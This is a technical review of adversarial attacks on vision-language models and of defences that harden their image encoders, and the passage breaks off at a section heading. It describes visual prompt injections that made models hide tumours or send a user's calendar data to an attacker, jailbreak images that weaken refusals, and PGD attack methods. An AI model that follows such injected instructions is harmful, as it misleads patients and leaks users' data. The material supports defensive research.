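# Adversarial Examples in the Training and Testing of Vision-Language Systems

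## What vision-language systems are and how attacks on them are generated

A vision-language model takes images and text and returns text, scores or actions. Such models write captions, answer questions about photographs and describe medical scans. When a company connects them to other software, they can also click through web pages or send email for a user. Like earlier image classifiers, they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person or, more often, a program constructs to make a model fail. An adversarial example may be a photograph with changes too faint to notice, or a screenshot with a line of pale text in the margin. Developers now generate large numbers of adversarial examples themselves to train and test models. Researchers disagree about how far this protects a model against attacks it has not encountered.

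### From pixels to words

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The image encoder is the neural network that turns this grid into vectors (lists of numbers) that the rest of the model can use.

Many vision-language models take their image encoder from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each training step, the encoders converted 32,768 pairs into vectors, one for each image and one for each text. Both encoders were then adjusted so that matching vectors pointed in more similar directions and mismatched vectors in less similar ones. This similarity is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point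 the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP can then sort pictures into categories without further training. Someone writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the category whose sentence lies closest to the picture wins. In the notation of *Robust CLIP* (2024), with φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder, x for the picture and tₖ for the sentence about category k, the answer is

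arg maxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)).

On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

The similarity scores behind such answers can be close together. CLIP multiplies the scores by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before converting them to probabilities. If a picture scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.22 for "wolf", and those are the only choices, a factor of 100 turns the gap of 0.05 into 5 and gives "dog" a probability of about 99%. An attacker who can shift the gap by 0.1, so that "wolf" leads by 0.05, gets "wolf" with the same probability.

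CLIP matches pictures with sentences but cannot hold a conversation. To build a system that can, Liu, Li and colleagues joined CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, and called the result LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). A language model represents tokens, which are short pieces of text, as vectors, so the picture must also be converted into vectors. The encoder turns the picture into features Z, and a projection layer, here a single matrix W, converts them into vectors H = W·Z of the same length as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA crops the picture to a square, cuts it into 576 patches and produces one visual token for each (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). These visual tokens go before the tokens of the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole sequence.

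Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned pictures. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 generated conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises. They kept the image encoder fixed throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this combination of a fixed encoder, a small projector and a conversational language model as the minimal template for vision-language systems.

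The template affects security in two ways. The encoder is often public, so an attacker can study it freely, and a model built around it inherits its weaknesses, as Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Once the picture has become tokens, the language model processes it and the user's text as a single sequence of vectors, with no firm barrier between them.

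### Budgets and access

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. A model M takes an image x and a text t. An adversarial example is an altered pair x′ and t′ for which

M(x′, t′) ≠ M(x, t), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and ‖t′ − t‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is usually the largest change allowed to any one colour value in an image. A budget of 8/255, for example, lets each value change by at most 8 levels. This definition suits images much better than text, because swapping one word for another has no obvious size. Many image attacks also work outside any such budget, since a clearly visible sticker or printed sentence can make the model fail. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong output, such as a chosen false caption, and untargeted if any wrong output counts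 as success.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show the direction to change each input value to raise the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients and often can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can then use a transfer attack, which is built on an available model and used on another. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest assumed something in between or a mix.

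An adaptive attack is designed or refined with knowledge of the defence. For instance, an attacker who learns that a product blurs every uploaded image can search for changes that survive blurring. Adaptive attacks may be white-box or black-box, and they can defeat a defence that stops every older attack.

### Building an adversarial image step by step

The standard method for images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

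xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

The loss L grows as the model's output gets worse. Its gradient ∇L has one entry for each colour value in the image, and the sign function keeps only each entry's direction, up or down. The step size α sets how far each colour value moves. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value.

With a budget of 4 levels, a colour value of 120 can move between 116 and 124. If the step is 2 and raising the value raises the loss each time, the first step gives 122 and the second gives 124. The third would give 126, which is outside the range, so the projection returns the value to 124. It stays at 124 unless the gradient changes sign, in which case the next step lowers it to 122. PGD does this for all the values in an image at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

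Mądry and colleagues had evidence that such a simple method is hard to beat. On two sets of small images, they restarted the search from random points, 100,000 times for some images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is still unproven, and evaluators now often prefer stronger test attacks such as AutoAttack, which combines several methods. Adversarial training runs the same kind of search during training, so that the model learns to behave correctly on the worst image the search finds.

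NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies the method to PaliGemma 2, a small open model from Google that answers in words. The model received a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question, whether to stop or go. The attack had full access to the model's weights but altered only the image. After four steps of PGD, "stop" still scored higher than "go", by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure also made the model answer "eject", which a traffic system's designer would be unlikely to plan for. This was possible because a language model can output anything in its vocabulary, whereas an older classifier could only pick a wrong label from its list.

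Text is harder to attack in this way. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared how many different inputs an attacker can choose from in MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model in which one image takes up 32 tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10^362,507 different values, while 32 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10^128. Pixel values are also almost continuous, so a gradient can guide the search more easily than it can with discrete words. The text attack took roughly twelve times as much computation.

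### The kinds of generated input

The faint pixel changes that PGD produces require the most from the attacker, who must control the image file and have the weights of the target or a similar model. If a product's weights are secret, the attacker must either build the image against another model and hope it transfers, or send the product a long series of queries. Transfer sometimes works. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which images built against public encoders made Google's Bard assistant give wrong descriptions. But a product may resize or compress an uploaded image before the model receives it, which can spoil the finely tuned pixel values.

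A patch changes only one region of the picture, but the attacker can change that region as much as they like. This suits an attacker who controls a sticker in front of a camera, or a banner advertisement in a screenshot that an AI agent will process. Building a patch usually requires gradients too. NVIDIA warns that a small shift in placement or lighting can break a simple patch. It considers such patches unlikely to work as physical stickers unless they are optimised under random movement and changes of brightness. A screenshot is an easier target because it has no camera noise or shadows.

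Typographic attacks use readable text to mislead a model about what a picture shows, and they need no gradients. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) took ten surgical video clips with visible bleeding and overlaid text saying there was none. Accuracy fell from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 100% to 42% for Qwen 2.5-VL. When the text falsely reported bleeding in ten clips without any, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues call these attacks prompt injections, but a false label differs from an instruction, and a model could learn to resist one without learning to resist the other.

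A visual prompt injection is a set of instructions in an image, screenshot or web page that the model follows against its user's wishes. The attacker only needs a way to put content where the model will process it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, followed instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background when a user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it. Both work at Brave, which makes a rival browser.

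Jailbreak images serve a different attacker, usually the user, who wants content that the model's safety training forbids. Qi and colleagues optimised an image, within a budget of 16/255, to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences. The image also made the model less likely to refuse a much wider range of harmful requests. For one request about a violent crime, the model refused in 70% of 100 samples with an ordinary picture but complied in 78% with the adversarial one, although the optimisation had not involved crime. The attack was white-box and transferred to some extent among three open models. A cruder jailbreak image shows the forbidden request as written text. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which this method got past the safety filters of OpenAI's GPT-4V without access to its weights.

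Attacks that rely on readable text are the most plausible against a deployed product with secret weights. If the weights are public, the attacker has white-box access and can attempt every kind of attack.

### Two demonstrations

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested such instructions on medical images. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The injected instruction was to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. They placed it in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image sent just before. They ran 594 black-box attacks on four commercial models from 2024, and a physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion. The results below pool the text and image placements.

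| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Making the letters almost as dark as their background hid the text but weakened the attack on two of the four models. The miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o and Reka Core remained about as easy to mislead. A reminder in the prompt to follow the highest ethical standards cut successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three. The sample was only 18 patients and all four models have successors, so the exact rates matter less than how easy the attack is.

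The second case comes from Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), which describes how the security firm got private data out of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Many products shrink large pictures before the model receives them. Shrinking computes each new pixel from a few of the old ones, so a picture can look harmless at full size and show readable instructions at the smaller size. When a user uploaded such a picture, the assistant sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address.

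For the attack to work, the testers first had to work out which shrinking method the product used. The attack also relied on the interface showing no preview of the smaller picture, and on the connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approving every action by default without asking the user. It also worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, another company's assistant. Trail of Bits gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. It recommends limits on upload size, a preview of what the model receives and a confirmation before any sensitive action, none of which involves training the model.

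### How researchers score attacks

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The figure means little without the number of attempts allowed. If an attack works one time in ten and the tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 65% of the time. The definition of success also varies. Clusmann and colleagues subtract the miss rate without injection from the miss rate with it, which gives GPT-4o a rate of 67%. Counting every missed lesion as a success would give 89% from the same answers.

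For captions, where a wrong answer can be wrong by degrees, many studies use CIDEr. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed it to measure how closely a caption agrees with what several people wrote about the same picture. The program reduces words to their stems and lists every sequence of one to four words. It gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole collection, so that "bald eagle" counts for more than "on a". For each sequence length n it then averages the cosine similarity between the weighted list g(c) of the caption and the lists g(sⱼ) of the m human captions:

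CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(g(c), g(sⱼ)).

The final score is the mean over the four lengths. Papers usually report it scaled up, so good systems can score above 100. Because CIDEr measures overlap in wording, a caption that gets one crucial noun wrong can still score fairly high.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024), which retrains CLIP's image encoder to resist pixel attacks, reports both measures. Under untargeted attacks on images at a budget of 8/255, captions scored up to 7.6 CIDEr points higher than with earlier hardened encoders. Under targeted attacks at 4/255, the success rate fell from 100% with ordinary CLIP to 0%. A 0% success rate means that the attacker's chosen output never appeared, but the captions could still be poor, so studies need both measures.

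### Uses and disagreements

Researchers use generated attacks to train models, to evaluate a particular model or defence, and to build shared benchmarks for comparing models. There are four competing views on how best to defend a model. Some researchers would train only the image encoder on worst-case images. Others would train the whole model, since an attack can also work through text or through the combination of text and image. Developers of deployed products may instead keep attacking their own systems automatically and retraining them on the attacks that succeed. Sceptics distrust any defence fitted to known attacks, because an adaptive attacker will look for what it leaves out. The disagreement is about whether robustness transfers to held-out attacks (kinds not used in training), how much computation a defence requires and how much it reduces clean performance (performance on ordinary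 inputs), and whether benchmark scores measure robustness in actual use.

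## The case for training the image encoder on worst-case images

On this view, a developer who wants to stop attacks on images should start with the image encoder. Many vision-language models share CLIP's encoder, so anyone who hardens it and publishes the result protects every system that adopts it. Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen retrains the existing CLIP encoder so that it still works in systems already built around it. Cihang Xie's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trains new encoders on attacked images from the start. Both groups claim to defend only against attacks on pixels and leave typed text to other defences.

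*Robust CLIP*, from Hein's group, gives good evidence that the encoder is the weak point. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, have different language models and connecting layers but use the same CLIP encoder. Images built to fool OpenFlamingo at a budget of 4/255 also cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 CIDEr points to 25.5. When the researchers replaced only the encoder with a hardened one, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images. The attack had targeted the ordinary encoder, though, and an attacker who has the hardened encoder's weights does much more damage.

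### The min-max objective

Both groups build on a formula that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of adversarial training in 2017:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for the correct answer and δ for a change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those within 8/255, and E is the average over the training data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The developer looks for weights that keep this worst loss low, which is the outer minimisation. The idea of minimising a worst case goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

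In each training step, the program takes a batch of, say, 64 pictures, holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each picture to find a version that raises the loss. It then feeds the attacked pictures through the network and computes the loss against the correct answers. Finally, it computes how the loss depends on the weights and moves them a little in the direction that lowers it. Because the attacked pictures were the worst cases for the old weights, the program attacks each photograph again the next time it appears.

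Changing the weights also changes which attack is worst, so a gradient computed at the current worst-case image might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, this gradient does give a valid direction for lowering it. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

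If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no permitted attack on that image can succeed, which makes the formula more attractive than patching one known attack after another. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a trained network may still fail against a better search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

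Two of their other findings shaped the later work on CLIP. Networks trained against an attack with a single large step learned to handle only the narrow set of images that attack produces, and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every picture, while larger ones did better. Robust classification seems to need more capacity than ordinary classification, which is one reason Xie's group turned to very large models.

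### TeCoA and the class names

CLIP has no fixed list of answers, so the formula needs a choice of what counts as correct. Ordinary adversarial training on category labels is a poor choice. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, it breaks the match between images and sentences on which CLIP depends. Mao and colleagues addressed this with TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, which uses the sentences themselves as targets. If z is the attacked picture and s(k) = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)) is its similarity to the sentence for category k, the loss is

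L = −log( exp s(y) / Σₖ exp s(k) ).

PGD searches within the budget for the z that maximizes this loss. Training then updates the image encoder φ to bring z closer to the sentence for its true category y and move it further from the others, while the text encoder ψ stays fixed.

TeCoA preserves accuracy on ordinary images from the categories it trains on, but loses much of it on other categories. After training on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the encoder classified 75.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, slightly more than the original CLIP's 74.9%. Its accuracy at identifying car models in ordinary photographs fell from 77.9% to 37.9%.

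*Robust CLIP* traces the losses to two features of the formula. First, it includes only the sentences for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so training can scramble the positions of pictures relative to other sentences. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the vectors' directions, so training can change their lengths without changing the formula's value. But LLaVA uses the vectors at their full length, and its projection layer was trained on the lengths that CLIP originally produced. A developer could fix the second problem by retraining the projection layer, but then could no longer simply swap in the new encoder.

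Some of TeCoA's early weakness came from its settings. The original version used two PGD steps, a budget of 1/255 and ten passes through the data. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), Hein's group got better results with ten steps and two passes, and later comparisons often use those settings.

### FARE and the original vectors

Hein's group proposed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor sentences. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new one with

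L = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x.

The attack moves the image's vector as far as it can from the one the original CLIP gave the clean image, and training adjusts the encoder to bring it back. Since the clean image is itself one of the permitted versions z, a low loss also means that the new encoder gives clean images vectors close to the original ones. A developer can then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projection layer or the language model.

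The researchers also proved that this protects CLIP's ability to match pictures with sentences. For any sentence, including those about categories outside ImageNet, cosine similarity changes by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ divided by the length of the longer of the two image vectors. If the original vector has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, no similarity score can change by more than about 0.1. This bound is too loose to rule out every error, because a change of 0.1 can be enough to make CLIP label a dog as a wolf.

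*Robust CLIP* tested the encoders on zero-shot classification and on captioning with LLaVA. Zero-shot classification means sorting pictures from a collection into categories without training on that collection, and the results were averaged over 13 collections. The captioning test used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. All the attacks were white-box and changed only pixels. For classification, the researchers used two of the attacks in AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. For captioning, they ran several rounds of a similar attack and used the rounds that took the most compute only on images that earlier rounds had failed to disrupt.

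| Encoder (training budget) | Zero-shot accuracy, no attack | Zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 | Caption score, no attack | Caption score at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

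FARE outperforms TeCoA mainly on clean images. At the larger training budget, its half-point lead on attacked zero-shot images comes almost entirely from one two-category dataset of tissue images, where both encoders score 50% even without an attack, no better than guessing. FARE does lead under attack in captioning, but its score drops from 102.4 on clean images to 40.9, so the attacker still spoils many captions.

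FARE also preserves CLIP's vectors only for images somewhat like those it trained on. On satellite photographs, which look very different from its ImageNet training images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, lower than with TeCoA.

The case for a hardened encoder is stronger when the attacker wants one particular output. Hein's group tried to make LLaVA produce each of six sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 pictures. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded. With FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255, none did, and with the versions trained at 2/255, only three and five did. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. The same attack was much less successful with 500 steps, so failures in a short attack would have been weak evidence of robustness.

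*Robust CLIP* also tests the jailbreak attack of Qi and colleagues against LLaVA. At 16/255, the original encoder let through 24 of 40 harmful requests and FARE let through 15, close to the 13 that got through with an ordinary picture. FARE therefore helped against an attack with a different goal and four times the perturbation limit used in its training. At 64/255, however, FARE let through 23. *Robust CLIP* calls this test preliminary and says it may overstate the protection because the attack was not redesigned for the new encoder.

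### Sim-CLIP and paired views

*Sim-CLIP* keeps FARE's freedom from labels but drops the frozen copy. The program feeds a clean picture and its attacked version through the same encoder, which gives vectors c and p, and trains the encoder to make them point the same way:

L = −½ [ cos(p, stop(c)) + cos(c, stop(p)) ].

The word "stop" marks a vector that the program treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without this or a similar safeguard, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every picture the same vector. Changes to a picture would then have no effect on its vector, but the vector would carry no information about the picture. Other methods prevent this collapse with very large batches or a second, slowly updated encoder, both of which need more memory.

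*Sim-CLIP* differs from FARE mainly in two ways. It leaves the length of the vectors free, as TeCoA does, and it compares the attacked picture with the current encoder's clean vector instead of the original encoder's. Its loss rewards agreement between the attacked and clean vectors but does not tie the encoder to the vectors that LLaVA expects. Only the starting point and the short training, two passes through ImageNet at a low learning rate, keep the encoder near them. *Sim-CLIP* argues for cosine similarity on the grounds that squared distance, which FARE uses, is a poor measure in spaces with many dimensions and favours similarity of pixels over similarity of meaning. The second objection is weak because FARE compares vectors, not pixels. The first proves less than it seems to, because squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 − 2cos, so the two measures then agree exactly.

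On ordinary COCO pictures, LLaVA scored 122.3 with the *Sim-CLIP* encoder trained at 4/255 and 121.9 with the original encoder. Under untargeted attacks at 4/255, it scored 90.3 with the *Sim-CLIP* encoder, 83.5 with FARE and 75.6 with TeCoA. But *Robust CLIP* reports 40.9 for FARE on the same task at the same budget, and 3.1 for the undefended model, which scored 13.5 in the *Sim-CLIP* tests. The most likely reason is that *Sim-CLIP* used a weaker attack. The ranking may well be right, but a stronger attack could change it, and the scores are a poor guide to how well the encoder would resist one.

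### Training on attacked images from the start

FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP all take an encoder trained on 400 million images and fine-tune it for robustness on about 1.3 million more from ImageNet. Xie's group suspected that such brief fine-tuning fits the encoder too closely to ImageNet, and asked what would happen if all of the training used adversarial images.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method called AdvXL to train image encoders of up to a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. These images have no category labels, so a frozen CLIP text encoder turned each caption into a target vector. To reduce the computation needed, the researchers first trained for a long time on small images with weak attacks of one or two steps, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks.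 In a smaller trial, starting with one step instead of three made no difference to the final robustness.

The largest model classified 83.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly without an attack and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% under the same attack for the best earlier model. Under two kinds of budget that it had not trained on, its accuracy was 70.4% and 46.7%, about 13 to 14 points above the earlier records. These budgets limit the combined change across the whole picture instead of the largest change to any one value.

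AdvXL's gains depended on enlarging the model and the data together. With ImageNet alone, moving from a large to a huge model added 0.2 points of robustness. With ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many pictures, the same move added 2.2 points. AdvXL measured these gains on image classification and did not test the encoder inside a system that answers questions. ImageNet was part of the training data, and the held-out attacks were still pixel changes.

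In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, with half the captions from the web and half written by a model. During training, an attack altered each picture so that it matched the wrong captions in its batch, and the encoder learned to match it with the right one. Training had three stages, with pictures of 112, 224 and then 336 pixels a side and attacks of two, three and four steps. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

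The second defence comes when the encoder joins a language model. In ordinary instruction tuning, LLaVA learns to predict each token of a good answer from the picture and the tokens before it:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | picture, question, earlier tokens).

In the adversarial version, PGD first alters the image to make the correct tokens less probable, and the model then trains to predict them anyway. The researchers also let the encoder keep learning slowly during this stage instead of freezing it. This defence extends beyond the encoder but still depends on it. When the researchers tried the same tuning with the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model stopped working altogether.

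The table gives their results for LLaVA under untargeted, white-box image attacks that use the method from *Robust CLIP*. The question-answering column shows accuracy on VQAv2, a collection of questions about everyday photographs. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then under attack at 4/255 and at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score on COCO | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
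| Original CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5% / 0.3% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 61.8% / 31.3% / 22.4% |
| FARE (4/255) | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4% / 30.5% / 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8% / 59.6% / 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP with attacks in instruction tuning (8/255) | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5% / 61.0% / 52.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder alone, which supports the case for training it on worst-case images. Under attacks at 4/255, LLaVA kept more than four fifths of its ordinary caption score with ΔCLIP and half with FARE. In zero-shot classification at the same attack strength, accuracy on car photographs was 88.0% with ΔCLIP and 12.7% with FARE. Satellite pictures were again an exception, with 5.0% for ΔCLIP and 11.1% for FARE.

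However, the comparison is tilted in favor of adversarial pre-training, because ΔCLIP is a larger network than the other encoders, takes in higher-resolution images and learned from far more varied data. *Double Visual Defense* reports little or no loss of clean performance, but an ordinary encoder of the same size, trained on the same images, might have done better on clean images. Size alone is unlikely to explain the wide gap in robustness, since the ordinary encoders score close to zero under attack whatever they trained on. It remains unclear how much of the gap comes from the longer adversarial training and how much from the larger network and better data.

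The encoder alone was also not enough against targeted attacks with a large budget. When LLaVA had ΔCLIP but ordinary instruction tuning, attacks at 16/255 that aimed for one insulting sentence succeeded on nine of ten pictures. With adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255, they succeeded on none, and the average success rate over six target sentences was 3.3%. The average was 65.0% for FARE and 26.7% for TeCoA. TeCoA's lower rate may not be a real strength, since its captions fit the pictures worse even where the attacks fail, and the researchers suspect that the model relies less on the picture.

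With pixel changes of up to 16/255, some of the pictures built to attack the doubly defended models seemed to contain readable parts of the target sentence, although the attack was not designed to produce text. A plausible explanation is that faint noise no longer changed the models' output, so the search settled on spelling out the sentence. If so, the training worked as intended, because the attacker now has to make a change that a person could notice. But the attack has become typographic, and training on small pixel changes does not teach a model to resist misleading text. The researchers suggest adding pictures with misleading text to the training, but they did not test this. The evidence is also limited to a few sample pictures, with no count of how often text appeared.

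### Refinements in 2026

Few groups can train on a billion pictures, and recent work has mostly looked for better ways to repair the existing CLIP. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to FARE. Their loss is

L = max( cos(φ(z), wrong caption) − cos(φ(z), right caption) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖².

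The first term penalizes the encoder when the attacked picture's similarity score with its own caption is less than 0.2 above its score with the most similar wrong caption in the batch. If the scores are 0.25 and 0.20, the penalty is 0.15, the amount by which the gap falls short of 0.2. When the researchers used the least similar wrong caption instead, the task became so easy that the encoder learned almost no robustness. The second term is the one used in FARE.

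All the competing methods were trained on COCO, so the comparison is fairer than most. At 4/255, average zero-shot accuracy rose from FARE's 21.6% to 23.0%, and the average caption score rose from 30.6 to 32.7. On clean images, accuracy fell slightly from 58.3% to 57.4%, and the caption score from 82.7 to 80.8. In a test at 2/255, training with captions alone gave an average caption score of 30.1, FARE's term alone gave 39.2, and the two together gave 41.5. The captions help, but most of the robustness comes from FARE's term, which keeps the encoder's output close to CLIP's original vectors.

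Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, change the training data as well. They argue that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training, so they use a million picture-caption pairs from the web and the same contrastive loss, but replace the clean pictures with attacked ones. The attack alters all the pictures in a batch together to disrupt the matching between pictures and captions across the batch. Two more loss terms keep the encoder's vectors and its matching probabilities from drifting.

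Their encoders are smaller than those in the other papers and were trained with two PGD steps at 1/255. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the full method averaged 37.7% accuracy over 14 image datasets, against 32.2% for TeCoA and 21.0% for FARE. On ImageNet, a rival method that trains on ImageNet's labels did better under PGD, with 39.4% against 31.2%. Training on the web pairs thus gave robustness that carried over better to other images, but not to larger budgets. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, its accuracy was 4.0%.

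The same experiments show that scores can depend heavily on the attack used for testing. TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that guides the encoder's attention with text, scored 37.9% under PGD, close to the new method's 39.2%, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found a related weakness in the attacks used for training. These attacks usually alter a picture to make it less similar to a single sentence, "A photo of a" followed by the category. Only 64.8% of the attacked pictures had also become less similar to a fuller description of the animal shown. The researchers therefore train with attacks that target the average of several descriptions, and report at least 3.85 points more zero-shot accuracy under attack than earlier methods.

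### The pull of the original vectors

FARE keeps its vectors close to CLIP's, which is convenient but may also limit how robust it can become. In the experiments of Xing and colleagues, FARE had the best clean accuracy of all the retrained encoders, 59.5%, but much lower accuracy under attack than TeCoA. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* suggests that FARE is less robust because matching the original vectors narrows the range of attacks used in training.

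A more basic reason may be that FARE's loss penalises an encoder for failing to recover details that no encoder could recover from the attacked picture. CLIP's vector for a picture probably records some details so faint that a change within the budget can erase them. A robust encoder would do better to ignore these details, which means moving away from the original vectors.

The evidence for such a limit is mixed. In *Robust CLIP*, which used a larger encoder and stronger training attacks, FARE was about as robust as TeCoA in zero-shot classification and better in captioning, so its poor results elsewhere may be partly due to weak training. A pull towards the original vectors is not always harmful, either. When Xing and colleagues added only the term that limits drift in the vectors, clean accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.5% and robustness stayed the same. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning*,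 robustness fell when the pull was weaker than the chosen setting and when it was much stronger. The problem seems to arise when closeness to CLIP is the only goal.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a compromise that sets a separate limit on how far each picture's vector may drift, derived from the original text encoder's responses. ΔCLIP avoids the problem because it never had old vectors to preserve. But to use it in an existing LLaVA, a developer has to retrain the projection layer and language model, which learned to work with CLIP's vectors.

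## The case for training the whole model on attacks

An attacker usually cares about the text a model produces, such as a false caption, a wrong answer or instructions the model should have refused to give. The encoder's vectors matter only as a means of changing that text. Supporters of training the whole model therefore want developers to compute training attacks through the language model as well as the encoder, and to train both on them.

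Training the whole model might address some of FARE's limits. FARE's loss penalises every movement of a picture's vector, even one that would not change the answer. FARE also leaves the language model unchanged, although that model might learn to answer correctly from slightly damaged vectors. Hardening the encoder also does little about a harmful request written in plain letters in a picture, because a good encoder reads the letters correctly and the language model has to refuse.

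Training the whole model on attacks has so far worked well for teaching refusals but only modestly for keeping descriptions accurate, where most of the robustness still comes from the encoder.

### Attacking the whole answer

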